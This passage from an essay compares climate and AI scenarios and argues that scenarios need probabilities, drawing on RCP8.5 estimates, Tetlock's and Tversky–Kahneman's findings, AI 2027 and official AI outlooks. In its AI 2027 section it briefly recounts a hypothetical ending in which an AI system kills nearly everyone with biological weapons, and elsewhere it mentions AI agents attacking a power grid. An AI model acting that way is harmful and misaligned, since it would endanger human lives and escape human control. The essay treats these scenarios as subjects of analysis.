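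Sarofim, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble*, estimated the probability that the extra energy trapped in 2100 will exceed 8.5 watts per square metre. They took 10,000 possible emissions paths, based on experts' forecasts of population, economic growth and emissions per unit of growth, and ran each through 1,001 versions of a simple climate model. About 0.5% of the roughly ten million combinations exceeded that level in 2100. A reader who assumed that a scenario from the top tenth of the literature had a 10% chance would have overestimated it by a factor of about 20. The chance rises to about 7% in 2150 and 20% in 2300.

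The chance that *emissions* in 2100 will exceed those in the highest scenario is much lower, about 0.03%. The two figures differ mainly because land and oceans might absorb less carbon than expected, or warming might release more methane. A reader who dismissed RCP8.5 because its assumptions about coal were absurd would therefore have underestimated the chance of equal warming for other reasons.

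Grübler and Nakicenovic were also partly right, because the probabilities depend heavily on the method and soon go out of date. Six computer models in an earlier study gave a typical estimate of 87 billion tonnes, while the experts in Ho and colleagues' study gave 58. Sarofim (2026) says in *Certainties and Uncertainties* that the emissions forecasts behind the ten-million-run study are already outdated, because renewable energy and storage have improved faster than the experts expected. But these are disagreements about whether the highest pathway is unlikely or extremely unlikely. Even rough probabilities would have stopped people calling it business as usual.

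Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out scenarios for the next round of climate modelling in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*. The new highest pathway is lower than the old one. On 16 May 2026, President Trump wrote that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Yandell (2026) replied in *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios* that the revision was scheduled and partly reflected the world's progress in moving away from fossil fuels. Warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 under the new highest pathway, according to IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*. If scientists had given the old pathway a low probability from the start, they could have answered that the world had done what they expected. Trump might have ignored that, but the public record would have been clearer.

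### Where the comparison with AI fails

Climate scientists can place every scenario on a common scale, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide, and compare it with actual emissions each year. AI scenarios have no such scale. AI companies becoming as powerful as governments and someone using AI to start a pandemic are different kinds of danger, so nobody can say which is "higher".

Climate scientists also broadly agree about the physics, and most of their dispute over scenarios was about what people would choose to burn. AI researchers disagree both about social choices and about how a superintelligence would behave. Probabilities for AI scenarios therefore have less evidence behind them, which makes Grübler and Nakicenovic's objection stronger. But Schneider's argument still applies, because readers of AI scenarios have to guess the likelihoods with even less help.

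Climate and AI scenarios also differ in how much time they allow. Researchers spent two decades working out how likely the climate scenarios were and still had most of the century left to use the answer, whereas many AI scenarios end by 2030.

Some uses of scenarios don't depend on probabilities in either field. Sarofim and colleagues defend continued research on the hottest pathway partly because it shows how damage grows across a wide range of temperatures. A power company can use a scenario in which AI agents attack the grid to find out whether its engineers could restart the system by hand. It needs a probability only when it decides how much to spend on fixing the weaknesses it finds.

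### How stories distort probabilities

Scenario planners often say that imagining several futures makes people less overconfident. Philip Tetlock tested this claim for his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked specialists on Canada and Japan to give probabilities for those countries' possible futures, and then to imagine in more detail how each could come about. Afterward, they gave higher probabilities to many of the futures they had imagined, so that their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%.

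Suppose a specialist considers three possible futures for Quebec, only one of which can happen. She thinks carefully about each, finds them all quite believable, and gives them 50%, 40% and 35%. These add up to 125%, so at least one figure is too high. Reducing them in proportion to total 100% would give 40%, 32% and 28%.

Tetlock found that the scenario exercise did the most harm to the forecasts of experts who drew on many ideas. These experts usually forecast better than those with one big theory, but they were also better at imagining how unlikely things could happen. The theorists mostly rejected futures that did not fit their theory, so the exercise affected them less.

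Other researchers have found the same pattern. Ho and colleagues explain that when people judge one possible outcome, they look for evidence in its favour and neglect the alternatives. In a study at the 2015 Paris climate conference, many delegates gave probabilities that added up to far more than 100%. People also tend to start from equal probabilities, so someone who sees four scenarios is drawn towards 25% for each, and someone who sees five is drawn towards 20%.

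Adding detail to a story causes a related mistake, the *conjunction error*, in which people judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14% and the second's was 0.47%. The second figure should have been lower, because every future with an invasion and a suspension is also a future with a suspension. The invasion made the suspension easier to believe by giving the forecasters a reason for it.

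Granger Morgan and David Keith applied this finding to the climate scenarios in 2008. They argued that the more detail a storyline has, the more probable most people think it is, and the harder they find it to imagine other ways of reaching the same outcome. Readers may therefore overestimate the chance of the story they have read, and underestimate the overall danger because they overlook other ways it could happen.

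These experiments don't show that experts should stop writing scenarios. Tetlock could see the mistake in his exercise because he had asked the specialists for numbers and could add them up. If he had asked them only which futures were plausible, they might have been just as mistaken, and nobody would have known.

### AI 2027

The best-known AI scenario is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI systems take over the work of AI research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. It has two endings. In one, the United States and China keep racing, and an AI system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the leading American company slows down long enough to make its AI obedient, and a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

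The story gives no probability for itself or for either ending. Its authors compared the exercise to the US military's war games about Taiwan, and said that writing out the full sequence of events made them notice questions they would otherwise have missed. In a supplement, they published probabilities for when AI would outperform the best human programmers. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were later. A forecaster could, for example, give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still think a later date is more likely than not.

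Those median dates also limit how likely the whole story can be. If a forecaster thinks there is less than a 50% chance that AI will overtake the best programmers by the end of 2027, the story's probability must also be below 50%, because it requires that event and many others. Anyone who read only the main text could easily have thought the authors considered the story much more likely.

Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as a prediction. Vice-President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read the scenario and worried about some of the same things. After its authors published later dates, the Guardian reported in January 2026 that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. The authors had changed their estimates but had never forecast destruction on a particular date. This resembles Trump's reaction to the climate scenarios, although *AI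 2027* had invited it more by putting a year in its title.

The supplement helped critics be more precise. The blogger titotal, who also found the error in the LEAP survey, wrote a long critique of the equations behind the authors' dates. Nobody could examine the choice between the two endings in the same way, because the authors never said how likely each one was. Readers who split their belief equally between the two endings would give each 50% and leave nothing for the many futures that resemble neither.

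### Official AI scenarios

Governments have mostly followed the climate panel's old practice. In 2026 the OECD published four scenarios for AI in 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent speed or accelerates. It judged all four plausible and gave no probabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by more than 30 countries, similarly said that progress up to 2030 could slow, continue or speed up dramatically. It reported that experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI, and did not choose a figure.

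The report's contributors had understandable reasons for this. They had to summarise evidence that governments with very different views could all accept, and they thought the evidence about loss of control was too thin to settle the question. A single probability would also have become the headline, as the highest figure in the MIT study did.

But without probabilities, each government can plan for the scenario it prefers. A minister who wants to spend nothing can cite the stall, one who wants emergency powers can cite the acceleration, and both can truthfully say that experts call their scenario plausible. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel did give probabilities, and it rated moderate progress as clearly the most likely, which makes it harder to present an extreme case as the obvious one to plan for.

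By autumn 2026, AI systems had progressed beyond the OECD's stall scenario. Since the OECD had said only that a stall was plausible, nobody can tell how badly it misjudged the speed of progress. The mistake would have been small if its experts had given a stall a 3% chance, and serious if they had given it 40%.

The official scenarios caused much less public argument than either *AI 2027* or Hubinger's figure. That may be because they came from committees and had no dramatic endings, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of leaving out probabilities.

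### Can a scenario replace a number?

Defenders of unconditional probabilities say that a number commits its author to a position, can be checked and bet on, lets people compare AI with other risks, and exposes disagreement. A scenario without a probability does some of these things partially, and it exposes some disagreements better than a number does.

A writer who calls a scenario possible commits to very little, because if the events never happen, the writer can say that they might have. Detail does create a different kind of commitment, because a month-by-month account has to explain how each step leads to the next. A person who says "10%" can avoid explaining how an AI system would get hold of a biological weapon, but *AI 2027* could not.

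People can check a scenario's details against events, but they can't grade the scenario without knowing how confident the author was in each detail. Suppose it contains 50 predictions and 30 come true. If the author gave each prediction a 60% chance, 30 is the expected number. If the author gave each one 90%, about 45 should have come true, and the author was badly overconfident. Without probabilities, people can present the same result as a success or a failure.

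A scenario without probabilities does not tell anyone which bets its author should accept, because nobody can work out fair odds from a story alone. It can still suggest what to bet on. In *AI 2027*, AI overtakes the best human programmers in March 2027. Two people who disagree about that could agree on a test and a price for a bet, but each would need a probability to do so.

Bare scenarios are least useful for comparing AI with other risks. A story about an asteroid can be just as vivid as one about an AI takeover, though Ord thinks the danger from AI is 100,000 times greater. *The unconditional probability distributions of future emissions and temperatures* (Venmans and Carr, 2022) illustrates the problem with the example of a dyke that has to last more than 50 years. Its builders can't choose a height from a set of possible climates alone, because they need to know how likely higher seas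 are, allowing for whatever governments do in the meantime.

Suppose a taller dyke costs an extra €50 million and would prevent €1 billion of damage, but only if the world gets as hot as the highest climate pathway. Ignoring interest, it is worth building if the chance of that is above 5%. Sarofim and colleagues estimate the chance at about 0.5% by 2100 and about 7% by 2150, so although the scenario is the same, the taller dyke is worth building if it has to last until 2150 but not if it only has to last until 2100.

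Lempert and colleagues have a partial answer to this. They recommend testing each policy against a very large number of computer-generated scenarios to find a policy that does reasonably well in nearly all of them, and then finding the conditions in which that policy fails. In one study of emissions cuts, only two of the many uncertainties affected the best choice, namely how likely severe climate damage was and how likely large swings in the climate were. Officials needed a rough idea of those two probabilities but could ignore the rest. Lempert and colleagues accept that their method involves subjective choices, such as which scenarios to include.

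For AI, this method could test whether the case for a long pause depends on the total risk while the case for monitoring AI agents does not. Nobody has run such a study for AI in nearly as much detail as the climate work, and one would need a model of how AI causes harm that both worried people and sceptics would accept.

Scenarios are most useful for finding out why people disagree. Someone who reads *AI 2027* can object that AI research will run short of computer chips before it speeds up much, or that governments would step in after the first serious accident. Either objection gives a reason for disagreeing, which "my figure is 1%" does not. But a scenario alone does not show how large the disagreement is. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration understood the worried group's arguments and still gave far lower estimates. If the researchers had asked only whether the worried group's scenarios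 were possible, many of the sceptics would probably have said yes.
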